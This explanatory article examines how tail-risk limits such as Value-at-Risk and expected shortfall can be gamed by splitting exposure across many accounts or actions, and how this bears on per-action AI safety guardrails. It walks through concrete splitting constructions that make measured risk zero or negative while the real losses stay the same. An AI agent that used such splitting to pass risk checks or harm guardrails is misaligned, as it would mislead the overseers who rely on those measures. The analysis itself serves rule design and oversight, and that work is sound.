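# Can objectives based on tail-risk thresholds be gamed by agents that split exposure across many actions?

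## Tail-risk thresholds and what it means to game them

A tail-risk threshold limits how probable, or how large, rare bad outcomes may be, meaning those at the far end, or "tail", of a probability distribution. Regulators have long used such limits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year. Solvency II, the European framework for insurance firms, relies on a tail measure called Value-at-Risk, as *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet* (2017) explains. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn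 a numerical reward, now build the same measures into the training of artificial agents. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), however, frontier AI companies usually set thresholds on what a model can do and treat capability as a proxy for risk.

A *unit of measurement* is anything whose risk is computed separately, such as a flight-hour, a plant-year or an insurance firm. An agent that controls how its activity is divided into units might lower the computed risk without changing the real risk. Mathematicians have proved a good deal about when this is possible, but their proofs don't show that trained AI agents do it on purpose, and there is little evidence that they do.

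### Two measures of the tail

A *loss* is a random amount of harm or cost, where positive numbers are bad. The *tail level*, α, is the probability of bad outcomes that a rule tolerates or measures, such as 5%. *Value-at-Risk* (VaR) is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. *Expected shortfall* (ES) is the average loss over the worst α share of outcomes. Machine-learning papers mostly call it conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

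Suppose an agent does a firm's purchasing for a month, with these possible losses:

| Loss | Probability | Probability of a larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 6% | 4% |
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0% |

The first entry in the right-hand column that is no more than 5% is the 4% beside a loss of 10, so VaR at the 5% level is 10. ES is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, which are the 1% at 1,000, the 3% at 100, and one further percentage point from the losses of 10. That average is (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.03 × 100 + 0.01 × 10) / 0.05 = 262. The ordinary expected loss is 13.6.

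Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe VaR as the least one can lose in the worst cases and ES as the loss one should expect in them. They also warn against a shortcut, which in the table would mean averaging every loss of 10 or more. That average covers 10% of outcomes instead of 5% and comes to 136, about half the correct figure. This is why the correct calculation includes only one percentage point of the losses of 10.

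If the worst loss is 100,000 instead of 1,000, VaR is still 10 because it depends only on where the tail begins, but ES rises to 20,062.

A *chance constraint* requires that the probability of a loss above a stated limit be at most α. Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that this is equivalent to keeping VaR at or below that limit. The purchasing agent passes with a limit of 10 (a 4% chance of a larger loss) and fails with a limit of 5 (a 10% chance of a larger loss). A limit on ES is stricter, since ES is never smaller than VaR at the same level. With a limit of 100, the agent stays within the limit on VaR but far exceeds it on ES.

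Many papers specify VaR by a confidence level near 1, while others use a tail level near 0, so "95% VaR" and "VaR at the 5% tail level" are the same number. Papers that measure rewards instead of costs use the lower tail instead of the upper one.

### How a threshold enters an agent's problem

The threshold is most often a constraint on an agent pursuing another objective. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) have the agent minimise its expected total cost while a separately counted cost must satisfy either a chance constraint or a limit on ES. Their algorithms penalise violations of the constraint and adjust both the penalty and the agent's behaviour during training. Tangri and Calliess have the agent maximise expected reward, provided that the cost accumulated over the whole run exceeds its limit with probability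 at most ε (their letter for the tail level). *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes the corresponding limit on ES.

The tail measure can also be the objective itself. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse version, due to Chaudhary and colleagues, of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for tuning language models to people's preferences. This version maximises the average reward over the worst α share of responses instead of over all of them.

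Whether a tail-risk measure is used as a constraint or as the objective affects how much an agent can gain from splitting its exposure. Any reduction in measured risk helps the agent when the measure is the objective, but under a constraint it helps only if the limit is keeping the agent from getting more reward.

A limit on expected loss treats the purchasing agent, whose expected loss is 13.6, the same as an agent that loses exactly 13.6 every month. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes this complaint about language models, where a cap on expected cost gives no guarantee about rare but severe outputs, such as leaks of private data. The usual alternative is to mix a penalty for unsafe behaviour into the reward. Tangri and Calliess object on practical grounds that someone has to tune the size of the penalty, and a bad guess can give an unsafe policy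 or one that fails to learn. Chow and colleagues find VaR particularly useful where there is a well-defined failure state, such as a robot hitting an obstacle.

However an agent divides a loss, the expected losses of the parts sum exactly to the expected loss of the whole. Tail measures do not generally have this property, which is a drawback of using them instead of expected loss.

### What counts as gaming

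Let L be the total loss from everything the agent does, and let M be the number the rule limits. The agent *games* the rule when it changes its arrangements so that M falls while the distribution of L stays the same or gets worse.

One distribution of losses is worse than another when, for every amount x, the probability of losing more than x is at least as high, and for some x it is higher. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. Chittepu and colleagues use it in a safety requirement that a newly trained model's costs should be stochastically smaller than those of a reference model. They point out that the ordering is only partial. Many pairs of distributions can't be ranked, and for those pairs we can't use the definition of gaming to decide whether an objective has been gamed.

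The definition does not require intent, so a training process that drifts into a favourable arrangement games the rule just as much as an agent that deliberately plans one.

Some suspicious manoeuvres fall outside it. Suppose the purchasing agent insures itself against the losses of 10 and, in exchange, accepts a worst loss of 100,000 instead of 1,000. VaR drops from 10 to 0. But small losses have become rarer while the worst has grown, so neither distribution dominates the other. The agent has exploited VaR's insensitivity to the size of tail losses without splitting its exposure. ES does depend on the size of those losses, so it would reveal the manoeuvre.

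### Diversifying, dividing, repeating

"Splitting an exposure" can mean at least three things, and arguments about it go wrong when people confuse them. The starting example is a single gamble with a 4% chance of losing 100.

*Diversifying* replaces the original gamble with ten independent gambles, each with a 4% chance of losing 10. *Dividing* keeps the original gamble but records it as ten shares of 10, which all lose together or not at all. *Repeating* means taking the original gamble ten times, independently. All ES figures below are at the 5% level.

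| Arrangement | Chance of some loss | Largest total loss | ES of one part | ES of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gamble of 100 | 4% | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Diversified: ten independent gambles of 10 | 34% | 100 | 8 | about 21 |
| Divided: one gamble booked as ten shares | 4% | 100 | 8 | 80 |
| Repeated: ten independent gambles of 100 | 34% | 1,000 | 80 | about 213 |

Diversification changes the total risk by making some loss much more likely and a loss of 100 almost impossible. This is usually a good trade, and an agent that lowers its ES this way is not gaming the measure. Division leaves the total risk unchanged and lowers only the ES measured on each part. Repetition increases the total risk without changing the ES of each part. It can also amount to gaming, because the same ten gambles have an ES of about 213 when measured as one programme but 80 each when measured separately.

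The column for one part is worrying because an inspector who sees only that part reads 8 for both the diversified agent and the agent that has merely divided its books. The inspector also can't tell a single gamble from the first of ten. These cases differ in how many parts there are and how the parts move together, and an inspector can't learn either from one part.

### Where the measure applies

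So designing a rule means choosing both the risk measure, VaR or ES, and what to apply it to. Let L₁ to Lₙ be the losses of n units, ρ whichever risk measure the rule uses, and c the limit.

- *Consolidated measurement* computes risk once, on the total: ρ(L₁ + … + Lₙ) ≤ c.
- *Summed measurement* computes risk for each unit and adds the results: ρ(L₁) + … + ρ(Lₙ) ≤ c.
- *A cap on each unit* requires ρ(Lᵢ) ≤ c for every unit and leaves n free.

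Consolidated measurement rules out gaming if the total includes all of the agent's exposure. VaR and ES depend only on the distribution of the loss they are applied to, so if the total's distribution stays the same, both measures stay the same. If the distribution gets worse in the sense above, neither ES nor VaR can fall, despite VaR's bad reputation. Including all of the exposure is difficult when an agent can act through accounts or helpers that the measurer does not know about.

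The choice of risk measure matters when each part of a position is measured separately and the results are summed. Acerbi and Tasche picture a bank whose branches each hold capital against their own risk, with a regulator who hopes that the branch amounts add up to enough for the bank. *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet* considers a firm that distributes its future net worth over a network of subentities, each with its own capital requirement. In *Theory and Practice of Risk Measurement*, Ruodu Wang (2016) divides a fixed loss X into parts that sum to X and subtracts the summed risk of the parts from the risk of the whole: ρ(X) − (ρ(X₁) + … + ρ(Xₙ)). He calls the difference *regulatory arbitrage*, and *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (2020) describes it as the extent to which an agent can weaken a regulatory constraint by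 splitting its position. The difference is never positive if ρ is *subadditive*, meaning that the risk of the whole never exceeds the summed risk of its parts. ES is subadditive, but VaR is not.

A cap on each unit fails whichever measure it uses. Suppose the purchasing agent, with its ES of 262, faces an ES cap of 50 per account. It opens six accounts and books a sixth of every loss to each. Both VaR and ES scale with size (*Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002) lists this among VaR's properties), so each account has an ES of 262 / 6, or about 44. All six pass, and the firm faces the same losses as before. In general, under a cap of c, the agent can pass by splitting its losses into any number of equal shares at or above ρ(L)/c. Adding up the accounts' ES figures would have caught this agent, because the total is still 262.

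The argument also works without scaling. An agent can take any exposure that passes the cap and has some chance of doing harm, and create n units that each carry that exposure. Every unit passes because it is identical to one that passed, but the total exposure is n times as large, and the agent can make n as large as it likes. Because the argument uses no property of ρ, it works against VaR, ES, expected loss and even a cap on the largest possible loss. For example, a thousand units that can each lose at most 100 can together lose 100,000. The rule therefore needs to limit the number of units or measure the total, since a better risk measure alone would not fix the problem.

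Caps of this form are common in proposals for AI safety because a single action or answer is easiest to check. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail, a separate AI system that estimates the probability that a candidate action leads to harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) looks for mathematical guarantees that the true probability of harm from a proposed action is below a given level. Such an estimate may well include long-term consequences, in which case an action that only makes sense as a step in a harmful plan could fail the check. But the threshold still applies to one action at a time and does not limit how many actions pass.

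*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets separate thresholds for individual answers and for the system as a whole. Its guardrail withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above the odds if the predictor stayed silent. The system-level threshold applies to the probability that deploying the predictor with this guardrail causes harm. To connect the two thresholds, Bengio and colleagues need a further argument about training. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and that training is unlikely to produce one.

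## When the parts measure less than the whole

Summed measurement is safe only if the risk measure is subadditive. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, made subadditivity one of four properties that a risk measure should have, and they call a measure with all four *coherent*. For a risk measure ρ and losses L₁ and L₂, the properties are:

- *Subadditivity*: ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂).
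- *Homogeneity*: multiplying a loss by a positive number multiplies its risk by the same number.
- *Monotonicity*: if L₁ is at least as large as L₂ in every outcome, then ρ(L₁) ≥ ρ(L₂).
- *Translation invariance*: adding a sure cost of c to a loss adds c to its risk.

VaR has the last three properties but not the first, subadditivity. Acerbi and Tasche consider this so serious that they refuse to call VaR a risk measure, and they compare using it to measuring temperature with a barometer.

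Not everyone accepts the axiom. Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity Re–Examined*, report an objection by Dhaene and co-authors about a trader who corners a market. The combined position may be impossible to sell quickly except at fire-sale prices, so combining two holdings can create risk. But the combined loss is then larger than L₁ + L₂, because holding both positions changes how much each can lose. Subadditivity only concerns the sum of two given losses, so the example is a reason to model the total loss properly but only a weak reason to give up the axiom.

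### One loan or two

Suppose an agent lends 100 to a borrower who repays everything with probability 96% and nothing with probability 4%. This is the single gamble from the earlier comparison of diversifying, dividing and repeating. At the 5% tail level, its ES is 80, but its VaR is 0 because the chance of losing anything is below 5%.

Now suppose the agent lends 50 to each of two such borrowers, whose defaults are independent.

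| Total loss | Probability | Probability of a larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.16% | 7.84% |
| 50 | 7.68% | 0.16% |
| 100 | 0.16% | 0% |

The chance of at least one default is 7.84%, which is above 5%, so the combined VaR is 50. The combined ES is (0.0016 × 100 + 0.0484 × 50) / 0.05 = 51.6. Each loan of 50 alone has a VaR of 0 and an ES of 40. VaR is therefore not subadditive, because 50 is more than 0 + 0, but subadditivity holds for ES, because 51.6 is less than 40 + 40.

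The same 100 can go to more borrowers:

| Loans | VaR of the total | Sum of separate VaRs | ES of the total | Sum of separate ESs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Two of 50 | 50 | 0 | 51.6 | 80 |
| Ten of 10 | 20 | 0 | about 21 | 80 |
| A hundred of 1 | 7 | 0 | about 8.5 | 80 |

If the rule measures the total, an agent that wants a low VaR should lend everything to one borrower. Spreading the money over a hundred borrowers makes a catastrophic loss almost impossible, yet it raises VaR from 0 to 7. With more borrowers, VaR would approach the expected loss of 4 but never return to 0. In a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Heath lists among VaR's undesirable properties that its use can discourage diversification. The incentive to concentrate the loans is bad, but doing so isn't gaming in the strict sense, because neither distribution of losses dominates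 the other.

If the rule measures each loan alone and adds the results, the incentive reverses. Every row then reads 0, and so would much larger programmes. An agent could make a hundred loans of 50, with an expected loss of 200 and a VaR of 350 on the total, and the summed VaR would still be 0. This does amount to gaming when the agent gets there by rearranging loans it already has. Moving the two loans of 50 from one firm into two separately measured firms leaves the total loss exactly as it was, and measured risk drops from 50 to 0. Tasche mentions this incentive to split a large firm into two smaller ones. (Here the loans are independent bets to begin with; cutting up a single fixed loss is a further step.)

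The same defect makes it hard to divide a limit within a firm. The two loans together need capital of 50, or 25 each if the firm divides it equally, but either loan alone would need none. A manager responsible for one of them would therefore do better outside the firm. Tasche proves that, for measures that scale with size and vary smoothly, subadditivity holds exactly when no part's contribution to the total exceeds what that part would need alone.

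### Rare, lumpy losses

The loans cause trouble because VaR at the 5% level excludes any event with a probability of 5% or less. It excludes each individual default, but it includes the event that at least one loan defaults, because the probability of that is above 5%.

For n independent loans with default probability p, the separate VaRs are all 0 and the total VaR is positive whenever

p ≤ α < 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

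With two loans at the 5% level, the parts measure less than the whole when each loan's default probability is between about 2.5% and 5%. With a hundred loans, the lower limit falls to about 0.05%, so an agent that can add more loans can choose from a wider range of default probabilities.

The failure can also occur when losses vary continuously. *Fat Tails, VaR and Subadditivity* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two assets whose returns usually follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each asset also suffers an independent shock of −10 with probability 0.9%. At the 1% tail level, the shock raises the VaR of one asset only from 2.3 to 3.1. A portfolio with one of each has a VaR of 9.8, well above the two separate VaRs' total of 6.2, because the chance of at least one shock is about 1.8%, which is above the 1% tail level.

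Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, gives an example, due to Marco Avellaneda, of how large the distortion can get. A bond with a face value of 100 pays 2 with probability 99% and loses 100 with probability 1%. An investor can buy a hundred different bonds, which default independently, or a hundred copies of one bond. At the 5% tail level, the hundred copies have a VaR of −200, which makes them look like a sure gain of 200 despite a 1% chance of losing 10,000. The hundred different bonds have a VaR of 106, because the 5% threshold falls at three defaults, which lose 300 while the other 97 bonds pay 194.

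### Tails with no finite mean

The VaR of a combined position can also exceed the sum of its parts' VaRs when tails are so heavy that the expected loss is infinite. The standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability of losing more than x is x⁻ᵗ for any x above 1. The exponent t is the *tail index*, and a lower index means a heavier tail. The mean is finite only if t is above 1.

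At tail level α, the VaR of one such loss is α^(−1/t). If we add a second, independent loss from the same distribution, a very large total almost always comes from one enormous loss rather than two fairly large ones. The chance that the total exceeds a large x is therefore about twice the chance for a single loss, or 2x⁻ᵗ. Setting this equal to α gives a VaR for the total of about 2^(1/t) times the VaR of one loss. Subadditivity requires this factor to be at most 2.

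| Tail index t | Mean | VaR of two losses, as a multiple of the VaR of one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | finite | about 1.4 |
| 1 | infinite | about 2 |
| 1/2 | infinite | about 4 |

At an index of exactly 1, the approximation is too rough to show whether the combined VaR exceeds the sum of the separate VaRs. Tasche calculates an exact example using a shifted Pareto distribution with this index. At the 1% tail level, each loss has a VaR of 98, and the two together have a VaR of about 203.2, which is more than the sum of 196.

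Diversifying the loans made a disaster less likely, but VaR penalised it. That penalty is justified for Pareto losses with infinite mean. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves that the average of several independent losses of this kind is worse than a single one in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should therefore hold one whole loss instead of a tenth of each of ten. Adding up the VaRs of the ten tenths doesn't show the extra risk, because the sum equals the VaR of the one whole loss.

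This is the reverse of ordinary diversification, which usually helps because it pulls the outcome towards the mean. *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) explains that the effect reverses when the mean loss is infinite, because one then wants to stay as far from the mean as possible.

*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) proves that the penalty for diversifying can survive when every loss has a cap, so it can still apply to actual losses, which are never infinite. For any fixed division of the exposure and any fixed tail level, holding one loss is better at that level if the caps are high enough. A cap far beyond the point where the tail begins doesn't affect VaR. The penalty therefore depends on whether the losses behave like infinite-mean losses up to the sizes that determine VaR. Daníelsson and colleagues (2012) say that portfolios of non-life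 insurance, such as cover against storms, have tail indices around 1, and suggest that this is one reason most insurance treaties have caps.

### Losses that peak at different times

VaR can fail to be subadditive even for losses with modest tails, if the losses depend on each other in certain ways. Pfeifer's *Correlation, tail dependence and diversification* constructs two insurance losses with VaRs of 50 and 40 at the 0.5% tail level that Solvency II uses. Their sum has a VaR of 100.

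The first loss reaches its maximum of 100 with probability 0.5%, and the second reaches its maximum of 50 with the same probability. Each maximum is just rare enough not to affect VaR. The two occur together with probability 0.4%, so each occurs alone with probability 0.1%. The chance of at least one is 0.6%, and the total is at least 100 in all of those cases. The mechanism is the same as with the two loans, except that these losses are far from independent.

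Correlation does not reveal this problem because it depends mostly on the other 99.4% of outcomes. Pfeifer can rearrange those outcomes to produce any correlation from about −0.95 to 0.79 without changing any of the three VaRs. This is a difficulty for Solvency II, whose directive uses correlation coefficients to combine an insurer's separate risks into one capital requirement.

Pfeifer repeats the exercise with lognormal losses, which the standard Solvency II model assumes. The lognormal distribution is skewed and has a finite mean. In one case, each of the two losses has a mean of 1 and a VaR of 7.97, so the VaRs sum to 15.94. Pfeifer then arranges the worst 0.6% of outcomes so that when one loss is most extreme, the other is only moderately extreme. Every outcome in this range then gives a large total, which raises the VaR of the total to 19.04. The correlation between the losses could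 again be anywhere from about 0 to 0.91.

If two losses always rise and fall together, their VaRs add exactly, as Tasche notes. The VaR of the combined loss can exceed that sum when the extreme losses only partly coincide. An inspector who knows the distribution of each loss but not how the losses move together therefore can't treat the sum of the VaRs as a worst case.

### Where VaR does add up

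VaR is subadditive for some important families of losses. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) gives the best-known case, which is losses that follow a multivariate normal distribution, at any tail level up to 50%. The result extends to *elliptical* distributions, whose contours of equal probability are ellipses.

In an elliptical family, all weighted sums of the losses have distributions of the same shape, differing only in centre and spread. VaR is then the centre plus a fixed multiple of the spread, and the multiple isn't negative for tail levels up to 50%. The centres add, and the spread of a total is at most the sum of the separate spreads, for the same reason that one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together. The VaR of the total is therefore at most the sum of the separate VaRs. For example, two independent normal losses with mean 0 and standard deviation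 10 each have a VaR of about 16.4 at the 5% level, and these add up to about 32.9. Their total has a standard deviation of about 14.1 and a VaR of only about 23.3.

Market returns often don't follow an elliptical distribution. Daníelsson's 2001 paper cites monthly data in which US and German markets had a correlation of 8.6% when both were rising and 52% when both were falling. An elliptical distribution is symmetric around its centre, so the two correlations would be roughly equal.

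The 2012 paper's main theorem covers a much wider class of losses, those whose joint tail behaves like a power law, as the tail of a Pareto distribution does. If the tail index is above 1 and the extremes of the two losses aren't simply proportional, VaR is subadditive "sufficiently deep in the tail region". The losses can be dependent, for example because both respond to the overall market.

The proof uses another triangle inequality. Far enough into the tail, each VaR is approximately a common factor times a kind of length, which depends on how the extreme outcomes are distributed between the two losses. When the tail index is above 1, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. Below 1 this inequality no longer holds, which matches the Pareto calculation.

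This is consistent with Pfeifer. A joint power law requires the pattern of combined extremes to look much the same at every scale as losses grow. Pfeifer's pattern occurs exactly at the tail level the rule uses and disappears further out. The theorem also gives no number for "sufficiently deep", so it isn't enough to certify a 5% or 1% rule without more information about the losses.

### The case for keeping VaR

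In 2005 Daníelsson and colleagues concluded from an earlier version of this theorem that nobody needs a more complicated measure than VaR "solely for reasons of subadditivity". They put the tail index of most financial assets between three and five, well above the range where heavy tails break subadditivity. VaR also needs less data than ES and is easier to check against later losses.

Their 2012 paper tests the claim on 49,141 pairs of stocks from the S&P 500 index of large US companies, with 5,000 daily returns for each pair. It compares the VaR of each pair with the sum of the two stocks' separate VaRs. It finds no violations at the 1% tail level, 12 at 0.5%, and 410 at 0.1%, which is still under 1% of the pairs.

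Violations become more common further out in the tail, although the theorem becomes more reliable there. Daníelsson and colleagues attribute this to the estimates. The usual method, historical simulation, reads VaR directly off past data. At the 0.1% level, only about five of the 5,000 days lie in the tail, so a few unusual days can reverse the comparison. The same problem appears in simulated data. With independent returns of tail index 3 and samples of 1,000 observations, violations appear in about 0.02% of samples at the 1% level and about 1% at the 0.3% level. A correlation of 0.5 raises these figures to about 1.8% and 6%. Fitting a smooth power-law curve to the tail removes most violations. In the stock data, it reduces them from 410 to 59 or 89, depending on how much of the tail the curve uses.

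This is good evidence about stocks picked without regard to the measure, but much weaker evidence about an agent that selects exposures because they measure well. Estimation errors also matter more for such an agent, since a search through thousands of combinations for a low estimated VaR will tend to find the ones where the estimate is too low.

The theorem also starts with a pair of losses and shows that some tail level is deep enough for them, whereas a rule fixes the tail level before the agent picks the losses. Whatever level α the rule uses, the agent can look for borrowers who default independently with probability 0.8α. Each loan has a VaR of 0, but the chance of at least one default among two is about 1.6α, so the total has a positive VaR. Tightening the tail level from 5% to 1% does fix the original example, because each loan of 50 now has a VaR of 50, and so does the pair. But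 the agent can respond by switching to borrowers who default 0.8% of the time. The stricter rule has then made each loan safer, but the sum of their VaRs is 0 again, however many the agent makes.

In their 2005 paper, Daníelsson and colleagues name three such exceptions: a pegged currency that occasionally devalues, short-term high-risk bonds that either pay steadily or default, and options built to have extremely heavy tails. They argue that such cases are rare, easy to identify, and need special treatment in risk models. That answer is reasonable where a supervisor looks at each type of asset, but weaker where the agent can create new exposures faster than anyone classifies them.

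Daníelsson himself had made the opposing argument four years earlier. He wrote that most risk models treat risk like the weather, which forecasts don't affect, whereas traders change their behaviour in response to risk measurements. He showed how a bank could use two option trades to lower its reported VaR to any figure it wanted, while reducing its expected profit and increasing its potential losses. The trades show that a bank can choose the shape of its tail, though they involve no splitting. A bank that can push its losses just past the VaR threshold can do so in many separately measured units, and the sum of their VaRs would include none of those losses.

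How well the defence works therefore depends on which positions the agent can take. An agent that can only buy large-company stocks has little to exploit under a 1% limit, but one that can make loans, sell insurance or write options can produce the rare, lumpy losses that VaR handles worst.

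## Dividing one fixed loss so that no part shows it

Each loan in the earlier examples had a VaR of zero because it defaulted less often than the tail level. An agent that can decide which account pays in which circumstances can get the same result without finding such exposures. It can divide a loss it already has so that every account has a VaR of zero and the total is unchanged.

To keep a fixed loss from showing in any part's VaR, the agent has to divide it by circumstance instead of by amount, so that each part bears the loss under different conditions. Equal shares rise and fall together, so their VaRs add up exactly to the VaR of the whole loss.

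### A loss of 100 with probability 12%

Suppose a late shipment would cost the purchasing agent 100 and has a 12% chance of happening. The VaR at the 5% tail level is 100, because the chance of a loss is above 5%. The rule measures each account separately and adds the results.

The agent opens three accounts and arranges for one of them, chosen at random, to bear the whole loss of 100 if the shipment is late.

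| Outcome | Probability | Account A | Account B | Account C | Firm's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 88% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late, draw picks A | 4% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Late, draw picks B | 4% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Late, draw picks C | 4% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Each account loses 100 with probability 4%, so each has a VaR of 0, and the three VaRs sum to 0. The firm still loses 100 with probability 12%, so this is gaming in the strict sense. Any detail that divides late shipments into three roughly equal groups, such as the minute of arrival, would work in place of the draw.

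Splitting the loss between two accounts can't bring the sum of their VaRs below 100. If the accounts divide the 12% probability between them, one must bear the loss with probability at least 6%, so its VaR is 100. Dividing the amount of the loss as well doesn't help. Each account's loss exceeds its VaR with probability at most 5%, so the probability that at least one does is at most 10%. In every other outcome, the firm's total loss is no more than the sum of the two VaRs. The firm's loss therefore exceeds that sum with probability at most 10%. Since the firm loses 100 with probability 12%, the sum must be at least 100.

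### Tail levels add up

The same argument gives a lower bound for any loss and any number of units. Embrechts, Liu and Wang (2017), in *Quantile-based Risk Sharing*, prove that an agent can always reach the bound when the tail levels add up to less than 1. For a loss X and n units with tail levels α₁ to αₙ,

the least possible VaR_α₁(X₁) + … + VaR_αₙ(Xₙ) = VaR_(α₁ + … + αₙ)(X),

where the parts X₁ to Xₙ can be any losses that sum to X. An agent with n units under a 5% rule can therefore report what a single unit would report under a rule with a tail level of n × 5%. For the shipment, two accounts give the VaR at 10%, which is still 100, and three give the VaR at 15%, which is 0.

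When losses vary in size, the construction for a loss that is never negative works as follows:

1. Rank the outcomes from worst to best.
2. Let unit 1 bear the entire loss in the worst α₁ share of outcomes and nothing otherwise.
3. Let unit 2 bear the entire loss in the next α₂ share, and continue in this way up to unit n − 1.
4. Let unit n bear the loss in all remaining outcomes.

Each unit except the last loses money with probability at most its own tail level, so its VaR is 0. The VaR of the last unit, n, excludes a further αₙ of probability from the tail, so it equals the VaR of the whole loss at the sum of all the units' tail levels.

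The purchasing agent's monthly losses in the first example had a VaR of 10. If the agent splits them between two accounts, the first can take the losses of 1,000, the losses of 100 and one in six of the losses of 10, which together have a probability of 5%. The second takes the remaining losses of 10, which also have a probability of 5%. Both accounts then have a VaR of 0, although the first carries nearly all the serious harm.

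For a loss that varies continuously, the reported total falls gradually as the agent adds units. The table applies a 5% rule to each unit and assumes that the loss follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, so the chance of losing more than x is e^(−x/100).

| Units | Combined tail level | Least total VaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 300 |
| 2 | 10% | 230 |
| 4 | 20% | 161 |
| 10 | 50% | 69 |
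| 19 | 95% | 5 |

With ten units, the reported total is already below the expected loss of 100.

Tail levels can differ between accounts, which matters for a holding company whose subsidiaries answer to regulators in different countries. Two accounts would be enough for the shipment if one had a tail level of 5% and the other 7%. A stricter level only makes the agent open more accounts. At the 1% level, it would need twelve for the shipment instead of three.

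Galichon (2021) gives an earlier version of the argument in *The VaR at Risk*, a note first written in 2008. He starts with a loss with a continuous distribution and a maximum, and divides the range of possible losses into bands, each with a probability below the tail level. Each trading desk bears the whole loss when it falls in that desk's band. A desk could approximate this payoff with ordinary call and put options.

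Bands don't work for the shipment because every loss is exactly 100. For such cases, Galichon has the parent firm pick one of at least 1/α subsidiaries at random to bear any loss. At the 5% level, twenty subsidiaries are enough for a loss of any size. He left open how much an agent could achieve with fewer, a question Embrechts and colleagues answer with their theorem.

Galichon compares his result with Modigliani and Miller's theorem that a firm's financial structure doesn't affect its value. Structure does matter under capital requirements based on VaR, because the same risk requires less capital when the firm is split into parts. He also warns that the example is far too stylised to model what happened in the credit markets in 2007 and 2008.

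### Why the split looks like a lottery

Members of an ordinary insurance pool typically each pay part of every large loss, so they all do badly together. In the best splits for VaR, by contrast, Wang and Wei (2020) point out that mutually exclusive losses, where at most one account pays, play an important role. Liu, Mao and Wang (2024), in *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing*, compare such divisions to gambling. They give an account a small chance of a large loss instead of a certain, moderate one, because only the moderate loss would appear in its VaR.

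The split can also occur without a central planner. Embrechts and colleagues consider firms that trade risks, each to lower its own VaR, with no firm allowed to take on more than the total loss. If the chance of any loss is no greater than the firms' combined tail levels, the same division is a market equilibrium, and the price of passing on a loss is zero. No firm would pay to get rid of its slice, because the slice doesn't count towards its VaR. Embrechts and colleagues call these slices "free-lunch" risks. They admit that firms care about more than regulatory capital, and prove a similar result for firms that minimise their expected loss plus the cost of capital.

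### Pushing the total below zero

Wang asks how large regulatory arbitrage, the fall in measured risk from splitting, can become when the agent may divide a loss into any number of parts in any way. He sorts risk measures into four classes:

| Class | Largest reduction from splitting |
|---|---|
| Free of regulatory arbitrage | Zero for every loss |
| Limited | Finite for every loss |
| Unlimited | Infinite for at least one loss |
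| Infinite | Infinite for every loss |

VaR belongs to the infinite class at every tail level between 0 and 1. This is worse than the examples so far, where the reported total fell no further than 0. Reducing it below 0 requires agreed payments between the accounts that cancel out for the firm.

Suppose the agent has twenty accounts at the 5% level. It divides all outcomes, including those in which the shipment arrives on time, into twenty events with a probability of 5% each, and assigns one event to each account. The account whose event occurs bears any shipment loss. Accounts 1 to 19 must also each pay 1,000 to account 20 if their own event occurs.

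Accounts 1 to 19 can each lose money only in their own event, which has a probability of 5%, so their VaRs are all 0. Account 20 receives 1,000 in 95% of outcomes, so its VaR is −1,000. The VaRs therefore add up to −1,000, although the firm's losses haven't changed. If the promised payments were a million each, the total would be −1,000,000, and larger payments would lower it without limit.

This requires about 1/α accounts. With nineteen, the combined tail level is 95%, and the theorem's lower bound stops the total at 0.

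A negative total helps the agent only if the rule gives it credit for account 20's apparent surplus. Galichon's version of the problem requires each unit's VaR to be at least zero, which rules out the side payments but not the original scheme. Regulators who don't count negative figures can therefore prevent infinite arbitrage, but the agent can still report zero risk.

Wang also identifies which *distortion risk measures* (weighted averages of VaRs at different tail levels) have only limited arbitrage. They are exactly the ones that never fall below the expected loss. This condition is sufficient because expected losses add up. If the measured risk of each part is at least that part's expected loss, the sum of the measured risks is at least the expected loss of the whole. VaR fails the condition, since the single loan of 100 had a VaR of 0 but an expected loss of 4.

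When arbitrage is limited for a measure in this family, the smallest total risk that an agent can report by splitting its exposure is the largest coherent risk measure that never exceeds the original. A regulator who adopts the original measure and allows unlimited splitting is therefore effectively using this coherent measure, which is lower than intended.

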